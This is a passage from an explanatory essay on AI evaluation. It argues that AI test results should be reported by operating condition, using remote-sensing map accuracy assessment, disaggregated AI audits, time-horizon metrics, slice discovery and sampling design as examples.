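# Reporting AI performance by operating condition: lessons from accuracy assessment in remote sensing

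## What does a single accuracy figure leave out?

Remote sensing is the observation of the Earth's surface from satellites and aircraft. One of its main products is the land cover map, which divides a region into classes such as forest, cropland, water and built-up land. All such maps contain errors. Since the 1970s, the people who make and use these maps have developed methods, known as accuracy assessment, for estimating how large the errors are, which classes they affect and where they lie. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems face much the same problem when they report test results. They often publish a headline figure, which is one score averaged over all the test cases. This figure may be arithmetically correct and still be a poor guide for a particular user, because performance varies with the circumstances of use and an average does not show that variation.

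### How map makers check a map

A satellite image is a grid of pixels, and for each pixel the sensor measures how strongly the ground reflects light in several wavelength bands. To turn the image into a map, an analyst collects training data, which are examples of each class with their measurements. A classification algorithm, or classifier, then compares every pixel with those examples and assigns it to a class, whether or not that class is correct.

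*Ground Verification and Accuracy Assessment* (Stehman, 2020) gives the basic steps for checking a finished map: select a sample of pixels from the mapped region, determine the class of each by a better method, compare it with the class on the map, and estimate accuracy from the results. The class determined by the better method is the reference label. It may come from a field visit, from aerial photographs, or from an expert who studies the imagery closely without knowing how the map classified the spot. The reference label is the best practical determination, but it can be wrong. The sampled pixels should also be separate from the training pixels, since reusing training pixels typically overstates accuracy.

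Assessors enter the results in a confusion matrix, a table that compares the map's labels with the reference labels. Stehman's teaching example has three classes: artificial surface, natural surface and water. The matrix below merges the two kinds of land, and each cell is a percentage of the region's area.

| | Reference: land | Reference: water | Total on map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map: land | 61 | 11 | 72 |
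| Map: water | 7 | 21 | 28 |
| Total in reference | 68 | 32 | 100 |

Overall accuracy is the share of the whole area that is labeled correctly, here 61 + 21 = 82%. User's accuracy measures how far someone using the map can trust a given label. The map labels 28% of the region "water", and 21 points of that really are water, so user's accuracy for water is 21/28, or 75%. Producer's accuracy measures how much of what is on the ground is labeled correctly. Water covers 32% of the region, and 21 points of that are labeled "water", so producer's accuracy for water is 21/32, or 66%. Machine learning researchers call these two measures precision and recall. Although the map is 82% accurate overall, about a third of the water is labeled "land". For land, user's accuracy is 85% and producer's accuracy is 90%.

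Merging classes can raise overall accuracy without improving the map. Stehman's original three-class matrix has an overall accuracy of 77%. Merging artificial and natural surfaces into "land" adds five percentage points, because confusions between the two no longer count as errors.

A class's true share of the population is its prevalence, which is 32% for water in this matrix. When prevalence is low, overall accuracy can be nearly useless as a guide to the class. Purdue University's *Remote Sensing Accuracy Assessment* illustrates this with a small grid, in which a patch of nine cells belongs to a rare class and all the surrounding cells belong to a common one. The classifier finds five of the nine and wrongly gives the rare label to twelve cells nearby, making sixteen errors in total. Within a box of seven by seven cells, overall accuracy is 33/49, or 67%. Widening the box to nine by nine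 adds only correctly classified background cells, so overall accuracy rises to 65/81, or 80%, with the same sixteen errors. User's accuracy for the rare class is 5/17, or 29%, in both boxes. A map that gave every cell in the smaller box the common label would score 82%, higher than the classifier, without finding any of the patch.

Which box is right depends on the target population, the full set of cases that a performance claim covers, such as all the pixels in a country. Assessors can divide that population into strata, non-overlapping groups that together cover every case, and sample each one. To support a claim about the whole population, the sample should be a probability sample, in which every case had a known, nonzero chance of selection, though the chances need not be equal. A sample confined to places near roads, or to the middle of large uniform fields, gives the remaining places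 no chance of selection, and those may well be the harder ones.

### The headline as a weighted mean

Let h stand for any one of the strata, a_h for accuracy within it, and w_h for its share of all the cases, so that the shares add up to 1. The headline figure is then

A = Σ w_h a_h

that is, the accuracy in each stratum multiplied by the stratum's share, summed over all the strata. The matrix above is an instance of this. Land on the map has a share of 0.72 and a user's accuracy of 61/72, water has a share of 0.28 and a user's accuracy of 21/28, and the sum is 82% again. The formula holds for any division of the cases into strata, including divisions that the tester never thought of. It has two ingredients, and only the accuracies describe how well the system does its work. The shares describe the mix of cases in the test.

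A hypothetical AI assistant extracts names, dates and amounts from scanned pages. It is right on 95% of clean scans, 80% of poor scans and 50% of handwritten pages. Its developer tests it on a mix of 70% clean scans, 20% poor scans and 10% handwritten pages.

| Condition | Share of test | Accuracy | Right, per 100 pages | Wrong, per 100 pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean scans | 70% | 95% | 66.5 | 3.5 |
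| Poor scans | 20% | 80% | 16.0 | 4.0 |
| Handwriting | 10% | 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| All pages | 100% | 87.5% | 87.5 | 12.5 |

The assistant's overall accuracy is 87.5%, but its accuracy isn't close to that on any of the three kinds of page. Handwritten pages make up a tenth of the test and account for two-fifths of the errors. The assistant would be wrong on half the pages in an archive of old letters, but a firm scanning its own printed invoices would get better than 87.5% accuracy. Depending on the mix of pages, the same assistant could score anywhere from 50% to 95%. Readers also can't work out the accuracy on each kind of page from the overall figure, because an assistant that was right on 87.5% of every kind would get the same score, as would many others with smaller differences between kinds of page.

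The weights also affect what a developer has reason to fix. Raising accuracy on clean scans from 95% to 97% adds 1.4 points to the overall figure, while raising it on handwriting from 50% to 60% adds only one point. A team that looks only at the overall figure would work on clean scans, where the assistant is already accurate.

Real maps have the same structure. Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues (2025) describe a comparison of several global maps of surface water in *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices*, a protocol published by the Committee on Earth Observation Satellites (CEOS), through which space agencies coordinate their work. The researchers placed a quarter of their sample in areas that were almost certainly land, a quarter in areas that were almost certainly water, and half in an error-prone stratum of shorelines, lakes and river banks.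 Overall accuracy was between 98% and 100% for every map, but in the error-prone stratum it ranged from 74% to 89%. With half the sampled points in that stratum, a plain average over all of them could hardly have exceeded 95%. The overall figures are presumably higher because the stratum covers little of the Earth's surface and is weighted accordingly. Someone choosing a map to follow a moving shoreline needs to compare accuracy within that stratum, where the maps differ far more than their overall scores show.

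An operating condition is a stated circumstance of use that can change performance. For a map, it might be a shoreline, a region, a season, persistent cloud or a landscape of many small fields. For a language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, it might be the quality of the input (such as clean scans or handwriting), the language, the length of the task, the user group or the tools the model can use. A condition differs from a class, which is the answer the system is supposed to supply, because a user can often recognise the condition in advance. For example, a clerk can see that a page is handwritten before the assistant reads it, and can send it to a colleague instead. This is the practical case for disaggregated evaluation, which reports a separate result for each condition or group.

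### Why maps are a useful precedent

Land cover maps and AI systems are built in similar ways. *Global Land Cover Validation* (Strahler, Boschetti and colleagues, 2006) explains that the most successful classification procedures are empirical, so they work from training examples and inherit the errors in them. According to Stehman and Foody's 2019 review, *Key Issues in Rigorous Accuracy Assessment of Land Cover Products*, standard software makes classification "trivially easy", but different training sets, algorithms and images can produce very different maps of the same place. Until someone tests it rigorously, each map is only a "pretty picture" of one possible state of affairs. Tyukavina and colleagues see a growing danger from untested maps as AI speeds up production, because producers can market maps on their looks and frequent updates without measuring serious faults.

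The class a map is made to show is often rare, and deforestation is the standard example. Stehman and Foody describe a region where 3% to 5% of the land has changed. A map that showed no change anywhere in that region would be worthless, even though it would be at least 95% accurate. Tyukavina and colleagues therefore ask for user's and producer's accuracy alongside overall accuracy, especially when the class of interest is small.

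Most people who use a map had no part in making it. Climate modellers, for example, take a global land cover map and assign physical properties to each class, such as how much sunlight it reflects. Strahler and colleagues observed that in many applications people used the maps without concern for their accuracy, because they thought anything was better than the older sources or that other uncertainties in the model were larger. A buyer of the document-reading assistant is in a similar position, with a mix of pages that the developer has never seen. The CEOS protocol advises users to be careful with a map that has passed only a global assessment, and encourages them to assess it for their own region.

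The comparison has a serious weakness. A map is finished, so an assessor can list all its pixels before drawing a sample, but nobody can list the pages that customers will give the assistant next year. Methods that rely on a complete list of cases therefore need some adaptation before AI developers can use them.

The field took decades to arrive at its present rules. According to *Accuracy assessment and validation of remotely sensed and other spatial information* (Congalton, 2001), only "a few brave scientists" in the 1970s asked how good a map from Landsat, the American series of Earth-observation satellites, really was. The geographer James Anderson proposed a target of 85% in that decade. *Landsat Classification Accuracy Assessment Procedures* (Mead and Szajgin, 1982) still reported that methods for describing errors had developed largely ad hoc. *Assessing Landsat Classification Accuracy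 Using Discrete Multivariate Analysis Statistical Techniques* (Congalton, Oderwald and Mead, 1983) applied the statistics of cross-tabulated counts to confusion matrices. Kappa, a coefficient that subtracts the agreement expected by chance, came with those methods, but current guidance strongly discourages it. CEOS issued its first guidance on validating global land cover maps in 2006. *Good practices for estimating area and assessing accuracy of land change* (Olofsson, Foody and colleagues, 2014) added recommendations on measuring change and estimating area. CEOS updated its 2006 guidance with a protocol that includes rules on reporting, published in September 2025 and revised that November.

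### The 85% target

Anderson's accuracy target originally came with conditions that were later dropped. Anderson (1971), in *Land-Use Classification Schemes*, proposed ten tentative criteria for land use maps made from orbital imagery. The first was a minimum accuracy of "about 85 to 90 percent or better". He wanted the maps to match the US Census of Agriculture, which collected land use data by enumeration and generally missed between 5% and 10%. Anderson, Hardy and colleagues (1976), in *A Land Use and Land Cover Classification System*, restated the minimum as 85% and pointed out that the 1969 census had missed 14% of all farms. They wrote that 85% to 90% accuracy was satisfactory for planning and management, but that regulation or tax assessment would usually require more.

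Besides the minimum, both documents said that accuracy should be about equal across the categories. The document-reading assistant, at 87.5%, would meet the minimum but clearly fail the equality criterion.

When the US Geological Survey (USGS) tested seven land use maps in an early application of the 85% target, six met it even at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, which allows for sampling error. The survey then pooled the results for the most common categories across all the maps, and one of them, Residential, fell short. Nearly all the residential land in the sample was labeled correctly, which is now called high producer's accuracy, but some land with other uses was also labeled Residential, which lowered what is now called user's accuracy.

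Many later authors applied the 85% target outside the conditions it was written for. In *Harshness in image classification accuracy assessment*, Foody (2008) found researchers using it for a global map with 17 classes and pixels a kilometre wide, for forest species on maps at a scale of about 1:5,000, and for the detection of change. Anderson and colleagues had been writing about nine broad classes at scales of 1:250,000 and smaller, and mentioned the figure only twice in 28 pages. Foody tentatively argues that they meant it for each class separately, not for the whole map, but Anderson's 1971 paper fits that reading poorly, since it refers to a minimum "over-all" level of accuracy. The evidence better supports his wider point that one target does not suit every map. Accuracy commonly falls as classes become more detailed, and he cites a drop of 21% in part of the US National Land Cover Data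 set between the broadest level of classes and the next one down. A target of 85% may therefore be out of reach for a detailed map and too lenient for one with a few easily separable classes.

Foody proposes instead setting the accuracy target for each application before making the map, based on what errors the user can tolerate. One group of ecologists wanted to know how ash and sycamore trees cluster in a mixed woodland. They could accept a map that missed half the trees of the species they were studying, as long as no more than 5% of the trees it labelled as that species were something else. The map could get the woodland's many other species wrong without harming the study, so Foody estimates that an overall accuracy of around 10%, rather than 85%, might have been enough.

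## Where do AI systems fail, and how are weak conditions found?

Someone who has decided which errors matter, as the ecologists in the mixed woodland had, still needs to know where a system makes them. Researchers have found conditions in which performance was far below the headline figure for maps, face analysis, medical imaging and language models. Finding such a condition before users run into it is harder, because a tester has to think of it in advance or have a way to search for it.

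### Cropland maps in eight countries

Agencies that monitor food supplies use cropland maps to decide which parts of a satellite image to watch. *How accurate are existing land cover maps for agriculture in Sub-Saharan Africa?* (Kerner, Nakalembe and colleagues, 2023) compared 11 public maps in eight countries, using 3,386 points with reference labels. The table gives averages over the 11 maps for four of the countries. F1, a common summary in machine learning, is the harmonic mean of user's accuracy U and producer's accuracy P, or 2UP/(U + P), so it is low whenever either is low.

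| Country | Overall accuracy | User's accuracy, cropland | Producer's accuracy, cropland | F1, cropland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mali | 92% | 15% | 44% | 0.21 |
| Kenya | 90% | 46% | 77% | 0.56 |
| Tanzania | 82% | 88% | 51% | 0.62 |
| Rwanda | 76% | 76% | 72% | 0.71 |

The ranking of these four countries by overall accuracy is the reverse of their ranking by F1. Mali ranks first on overall accuracy because only about 2% of its reference points are cropland. The map from Esri, a mapping software company, labelled none of Mali's points as cropland, yet its overall accuracy there was 97%, the highest of any map.

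Mali's F1 is low partly because cropland is rare there. When a class is rare, even a low rate of false alarms produces more false cropland than there is real cropland, which lowers user's accuracy. Rarity doesn't lower producer's accuracy, though, and Mali has the lowest producer's accuracy too. Kenya and Tanzania have similar F1 scores but opposite errors. In Kenya, more than half the land that the maps show as cropland is something else, while in Tanzania the maps miss about half the cropland.

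The best map on average can also be a poor choice in a particular country. WorldCover, made by the European Space Agency, had the highest mean overall accuracy and tied for the highest mean F1. But in Kenya it correctly labeled only 34% of the cropland, compared with 83% for a map from the University of Maryland's GLAD laboratory.

Nobody has fully explained the differences between countries. Earlier researchers blamed cloud, mixed land cover and small, scattered fields. Kerner and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a map's resolution and its performance, although finer pixels should help with small fields. "Country" therefore combines several causes that the comparison can't separate. It is still a useful condition because users know which country they are working in.

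### Faces and chest X-rays

The best-known early example in AI is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial products that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The 1,270 test photographs showed members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Microsoft's product was right on 93.7% of them. Its error rate was 10.7% for women and 2.6% for men, and 12.9% for people with darker skin and 0.7% for people with lighter skin. When the results were split by both sex and skin tone, the error rate was 20.8% for darker-skinned women and zero for lighter-skinned men. The products from IBM and the Chinese company Face++ were wrong on more than a third of darker-skinned women.

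*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test after the companies had updated their products. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had dropped to 1.5% and IBM's to 17%. Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the original study, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. This suggests that publishing a weak condition pushes the named companies to fix it but has much less effect on their competitors. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would stop offering the feature.

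The researchers chose skin type and sex as conditions in advance. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden stratification causes clinically meaningful failures in machine learning for medical imaging*, examined subgroups that the data's labellers had not recorded. One example is a classifier that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its AUC is the chance that it gives a random X-ray with the disease a higher score than a random one without it, and guessing gets 0.5. The classifier's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a chest drain in place, and 0.77 for those without a drain.

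A chest drain is the treatment for a collapsed lung, so patients with drains had already been diagnosed. The classifier did best on these patients and worst on those who still needed a diagnosis. Most of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains, so the overall figure mainly reflected its performance on the patients for whom it was least useful.

### Current language models

Today's models are much stronger, but their performance still varies by condition. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question six times. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers used the six answers to estimate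 how often a model would answer all four variants in a family correctly four times each, or 16 times out of 16. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure.

Some drop is inevitable when one mistake in 16 counts as failure. If the errors of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were spread at random, its single-try score of 97.8% would mean no mistakes in about 0.978¹⁶, or 70%, of the families. The actual figure was 92.4%, because most of its errors fall on a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Users can avoid the questions that a model always fails if someone can identify what those questions have in common. Intermittent errors are harder to avoid, so users have to check the answers.

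The table shows the share of families with 16 correct answers, by type of question, for four of the models.

| Model | Mathematics and algorithms | Reasoning and language | Space and position | Vision | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98% | 89% | 90% | 90% | 92% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 87% | 74% | 72% | 71% | 76% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83% | 83% | 74% | 62% | 74% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 93% | 84% | 62% | 48% | 69% |

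Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored seven points higher than GPT-6.1 Terra on mathematics and more than 23 points lower on vision. The lead on mathematics could be due to chance, because the test had only 40 families of mathematical questions, but the deficit on vision is unlikely to be. Reducing how much Gemini 4 Carbon reasons before it answers also affected the two subjects unequally, lowering its score by 42 points on mathematics and by only 3 on vision.

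The researchers had an LLM judge, a large language model that grades other models' outputs, sort the wrong answers by cause. It attributed 73% of them to visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects, and a second judge put the share at 72%. That share depends partly on the mix of questions, 58% of which included an image. After adjusting for the mix, models were roughly twice as likely, or somewhat more, to answer a question wrong if it had an image. The researchers also deliberately kept only questions that at least one model had failed in an earlier trial, so the results don't measure how often models fail in everyday use.

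Task length is a condition that testers can measure on a continuous scale. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives software tasks to AI agents and records how long human experts take over the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it then fits a curve to each agent's results. In its simplest form, the probability of success on a task that takes a human time t is

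p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, known as its 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on a new and harder set of tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The horizon is more informative than an average score, because it describes how performance changes along a stated condition. It is also easy to misread: at the horizon itself, the agent fails half the time.

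Task length explains only part of the variation in AI success. GPT-5, an older model, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that, on tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that between 2 and 30 minutes, the time a human needs barely predicts how hard a task is for AI.

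There have been too few long tasks to estimate long horizons precisely. METR (2026) expanded its collection to those 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them take a human eight hours or more. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time hardly changes under any of his variations, so the trend is more certain than any single horizon.

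These horizons also apply mainly to software, where a program can check the result. METR's November tests included some work that calls for judgment. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Even the wording of a question can count as a condition. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (Truong, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used three public benchmarks, covering questions about a conversation, common sense and data science code. A language model rewrote each question in the style of 1,200 invented characters, each combining one of 100 short sketches with one of 12 attributes, such as "teenager" or "native speaker of Spanish". A second step removed rewrites that had lost information needed for the answer. The study then compared ten models'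 scores on the remaining rewrites with their scores on a version in standard American English. For a single model, the change in performance varied by 15% to 80% across sets of characters, and models scored lower with most characters than with the standard version.

With 1,200 styles, some would score very high or very low by luck. But several styles did badly on all ten models, which luck wouldn't explain. A flaw in the rewriting could explain it, because every model saw the same rewritten text. The experiment makes a good case that style matters, but it doesn't measure how much worse real teenagers fare, because the styles are a language model's idea of how a teenager writes.

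### Choosing conditions in advance

People who knew the subject identified most of the conditions described so far. A radiologist knows that a chest drain changes how an X-ray looks, and an agronomist knows that small fields are hard to map. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the formal version of this "schema completion". Before the test, experts list the subgroups within each class that might matter, and someone labels the test cases by subgroup. This produces conditions that users can recognise, but it takes expert time and covers only what the experts think of.

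The questions that people find difficult are a poor guide to a language model's weak conditions. Kelly and colleagues had four people answer each question in a larger draft set. People were most accurate on vision, at 84%, and least accurate on mathematics and algorithms, at 76%. The models scored 83% on vision and 98% on mathematics. Over 19 narrower types of question, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64, so the types that people found harder tended to be easier for the models. The two sets of questions were not identical, so the accuracy levels cannot be compared directly, but the order is clear enough.

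A more systematic approach is to rate every question by what it demands. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) does this with ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a set of 18 scales that run from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven rate cognitive demands such as logical reasoning, and five rate knowledge of a field. The last two rate how unusual the question is and how much material it contains, because either can make a question harder without requiring more skill. In one of the paper's examples, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away may rate a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

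A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on the scales, producing nearly 290,000 ratings. To profile a new AI system, a tester runs it on these questions, plots its success rate against the level of demand on each scale, and reads off an ability score for each scale. The tester can then compare those scores with the demands of a new task. For example, if there were only four scales, a system with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) should fail a question with demands (0, 4, 1, 0), because the question needs a 4 on the second scale and the system has only a 2.

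Zhou and colleagues tried this on 15 models. A statistical predictor that used the demand ratings did better than predictors that used the question text directly, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes using the same ratings to estimate the risk of failure before a model answers, so that a user could pass a risky case to a person.

ADeLe's scales cover only what their designers included, and the first version has none for visual perception, where Kelly and colleagues found most of the errors.

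### Searching for conditions that nobody listed

The results of *Humanity's First Exam* also show how much a sensible set of categories can miss. Failing one of the four variants in a family only weakly predicted failing the others, whereas a model that lacked the underlying skill should fail all four. Among the 12 best models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any error had errors on just one variant. Different models tended to fail the same variant, however. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question but few failed the other three, so something that the category "spatial reasoning" doesn't capture makes that question hard for AI.

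A "slice" is a set of test cases that have something in common. Slice discovery algorithms automatically look for slices where the model does badly. A well-known example is Domino, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues described in 2022.

1. The tester collects labelled cases that the model did not train on, and records the reference label y and the model's prediction ŷ for each.
2. A separate neural network turns each case into an embedding z, a list of numbers that places similar cases close together. Domino uses a network trained on images and their captions, so that a picture and a phrase describing it also end up close together.
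3. The algorithm assumes that the cases come from k hidden groups. Each group j has a share of the cases π_j, a location and spread in the embedding space, a mix of reference labels P_j, and a mix of predictions Q_j. The algorithm looks for the groups that make the data most probable, scoring each case by Σ_j π_j N(z; μ_j, Σ_j) [P_j(y) Q_j(ŷ)]^γ, where N is a bell-shaped distribution with centre μ_j and spread Σ_j. It alternates between assigning cases to groups and updating the groups, until little changes.
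4. It ranks the groups by how far the predictions differ from the reference labels, and keeps the worst.
5. To name a group, it averages the group's embeddings, subtracts the average for the whole class, and picks the phrase from a long list that lies closest to the result.

The exponent γ in step 3 controls how much the grouping depends on the kind of error. At zero, the algorithm would group cases by appearance alone. At higher values, it favours groups whose members look similar and share the same kind of error. On the chest X-rays, it might return a group of images without a drain in which the reference label is "collapsed lung" and the prediction is "healthy".

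Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 problems in which they already knew the weak slice. It found only 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Such an algorithm can only find groups that the embedding separates. If the network in step 2 doesn't encode chest drains, the algorithm can't find a slice based on them at any setting of γ. People also have to interpret the slices. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 people 40 slices from Domino and a similar tool, and asked them to guess what the model was getting wrong. The tools helped somewhat compared with a simple baseline, but people had trouble working out what the cases in a slice had in common. A tester should treat a slice as a hypothesis and check it on new cases that fit the description.

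Remote sensing has its own way of searching, which uses distance on the ground. A single confusion matrix for a whole map carries no information about where the errors are. Foody (2005) proposed building a separate matrix for each location from the test points nearest to it. Comber, Fisher and colleagues (2012) used a smoother version in which nearby points count for more than distant ones. In its basic form, the estimated accuracy at a location u is

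a(u) = Σ w_i c_i / Σ w_i

where c_i is 1 if the map is right at test point i and 0 if it is wrong, and the weight w_i shrinks with distance from u. A common choice is w_i = (1 − (d_i/b)²)² for points at a distance d_i of less than b, and zero beyond that. Suppose b is 10 km, and the map is right at a point 2 km away, wrong at 5 km and right at 8 km. The weights are 0.92, 0.56 and 0.13, so the local accuracy is 1.05/1.61, or 65%. Repeating the calculation across the region gives a map of accuracy to go with the map of land cover.

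Nobody has to name a condition in advance, and a user can look up the place of interest. However, the radius b is difficult to choose. A small radius leaves only a few test points for each location, as in this example, where one more error would greatly change the accuracy estimate. A large radius averages a valley where accuracy is low with the surrounding plains where it is high. The method also assumes that places close together have similar accuracy, which fails at a sharp boundary such as a coastline.

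### Crossed conditions run out of data

*Gender Shades* is a strong argument for crossing conditions, because results by skin type alone or sex alone did not show how badly the products did on darker-skinned women. But crossing soon becomes impractical. For the document-reading assistant, three levels of page quality, 20 languages, six types of document and four lengths would make 1,440 combinations. A test of 5,000 pages would average fewer than four pages per combination, and many combinations would have none because real pages are not spread evenly.

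One solution is to create the missing cases. *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) describes a system that has language models write test questions for every combination of the attributes a user specifies. It guarantees each combination at least ⌊N/S⌋ questions, which is the total number of questions, N, divided by the number of combinations, S, and rounded down. That minimum is zero when S is larger than N. The paper's tests on medical and legal topics used 40 questions each, so with more than 40 combinations some would have had no questions. A model can easily write more questions, but they may be easier or harder than real ones in the same cell, and a tester would need some real cases to find out.

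Demand scales are another way to avoid testing every combination of conditions, because a tester can estimate one performance curve per scale instead. ADeLe's 18 scales, with six levels each, have about 100 trillion possible combinations but need only 18 curves. This approach depends on performance changing in a regular way along each scale. It may not, since Fithian found that difficulty for AI is almost flat across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes.

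For most developers, it is probably most practical to report performance for one condition at a time, and for pairs of conditions only when experts or a search algorithm have flagged them. Statistical methods can also strengthen estimates for conditions or pairs with few cases. The objection still applies to rare combinations that nobody suspects, since none of these methods can rule out failures there.

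### Merging can hide a failure

The second objection is that whoever defines the conditions can hide a bad result by grouping it with good ones. For example, the assistant discussed earlier has 95% accuracy on clean scans and 50% on handwriting. If its developer reports both together as "undamaged pages", the group's accuracy is 71.5/80, or 89%, and the report still looks properly broken down by condition.

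A merged group of cases can meet an accuracy target even if it includes a condition in which the system performs badly. Let a be the accuracy on the good cases, b the accuracy on the bad ones, and T the target. The group meets the target as long as the bad cases make up no more than (a − T)/(a − b) of it. For the assistant, which is right on 95% of the good cases and 50% of the bad ones, the limit with a target of 85% is 0.10/0.45, or 22%.

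This can happen without bad faith. Nobody meant to hide the X-rays without drains, but the label "collapsed lung" grouped them with the rest.

Critics may be tempted to report only the condition where a system did worst, but that result can be due to chance. Suppose a system is 90% accurate in every condition, and someone tests it in 100 conditions with 20 cases each. There is about a two-in-three chance that at least one condition will score 70% or lower through luck alone. That score would not reveal a real weakness, whether a critic picked it out or an algorithm found it by searching thousands of subsets of the data.

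Committing to the conditions before seeing the results stops a developer from redrawing groups to hide a failure, and stops a critic from searching for groups that show one. A developer who already suspects a weakness can still choose convenient groups at the start. Conditions set by someone else, such as national borders or a customer's own categories, are harder to manipulate. *Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that researchers should state and justify the choices behind their work, including the norms and assumptions that usually go unstated. For conditions, that would mean explaining why the boundaries are where they are.

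The most effective way to deal with categories that may hide weaker groups is to publish the result for every test case, along with its attributes, so that anyone can regroup the cases. Kerner and colleagues released their reference points and code, and METR publishes its raw results, which Fithian used to test whether task length was the right scale. For AI benchmarks, however, published questions can end up in the training data of later models. Kelly and colleagues therefore released 112 of their 544 questions and kept the rest private. An outsider who suspects that their "vision" category hides a weaker group has only 28 families of questions to work with, across all the categories.

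## How should test cases be divided among conditions?

Testers can rarely use many test cases. Once they have chosen the conditions, they must decide how to pick cases so that the result holds for the whole population, and how many to take from each condition.

### Known chances of selection

Olofsson and colleagues regard a probability sample as the most critical requirement of a sampling plan. A short calculation explains why. Suppose a population has N cases, and let y_j be 1 if the system is right on case j and 0 if it is wrong. The tester gives each case a chance π_j of selection, draws the sample at random, and divides each checked result by its chance. The estimated accuracy is

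A = (1/N) Σ y_j / π_j

where the sum covers only the sampled cases. Case j adds y_j/π_j to the sum with probability π_j and adds nothing otherwise, so over many repeated samples it adds y_j on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased, because its average over all possible samples is the true accuracy. In effect, a page with a one-in-ten chance of selection stands for ten pages. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, take this estimator, which Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952, as their baseline for testing AI systems.

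Statisticians call this reasoning design-based inference. Only the tester's draw is random, so the argument needs no assumption about how the system works or where its errors fall. The formula divides by each case's chance of selection, so the tester must know that chance. It must also be above zero, because a case that can never enter the sample never contributes to the sum.

Assessors often can't check every case they sample. Cloud may hide a pixel in every available image, or a site may be too dangerous to visit. Olofsson and colleagues ask assessors to report how much of the sample they lost for such reasons. An AI developer has a similar problem if some customers don't allow anyone to review their conversations. The estimate then covers only the remaining customers, and extending it to the others is a matter of judgment.

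### A biased sample stays biased as it grows

Kawano and colleagues show what happens when a tester ignores how likely each response was to be selected. They used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people talked with 21 language models and rated 68,371 responses from 1 to 100. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the person chose one to continue the conversation. At each later turn, the person chose between two responses. Because people rated every response, the researchers knew the true average rating in each of 63 groups (21 models times three types of conversation).

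They then drew samples in which rejected responses were about twice as likely to appear as chosen ones, and calculated averages as if all responses were equally likely to appear. Over 100 repetitions, the averages stayed biased even as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

People gave the responses they chose an average rating of 81.7, and the others 54.1. Suppose that 40% of all responses were chosen, so that the true average is 65.1. If chosen responses enter the sample at 0.54 times the rate of the others, as they did in the experiment, they make up only 26% of the sample, and the expected sample average is about 61.4. This calculation doesn't depend on sample size. A larger sample only narrows the confidence interval around 61.4, until it no longer includes 65.1. Meng (2018) named this the Big Data Paradox.

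The researchers set the strength of the bias at a level typical of online opt-in surveys, so the experiment doesn't measure how biased real reviews of AI conversations are. Some reviews could easily be more biased, since conversations often reach a human grader because a user complained or a filter flagged them. Having an LLM judge score every response would not solve the problem. The judge in this study scored chosen responses only about 5 points higher than rejected ones, while participants scored them about 28 points higher.

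The bias would have disappeared if the researchers had divided each rating by its actual chance of selection, so unequal chances alone did not cause it. A tester can therefore oversample a condition heavily, as long as they record the sampling rate.

Many AI benchmarks have no such record because their makers used whatever questions were available. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, mostly from leading academic conferences, and may have missed those that companies released without peer review. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the review found that 27% relied at least partly on convenience sampling and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A random sample from a convenience benchmark can give a good estimate of the score on the full benchmark, but it can't make the benchmark representative of anything else.

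### Proportional, equal and optimal allocation

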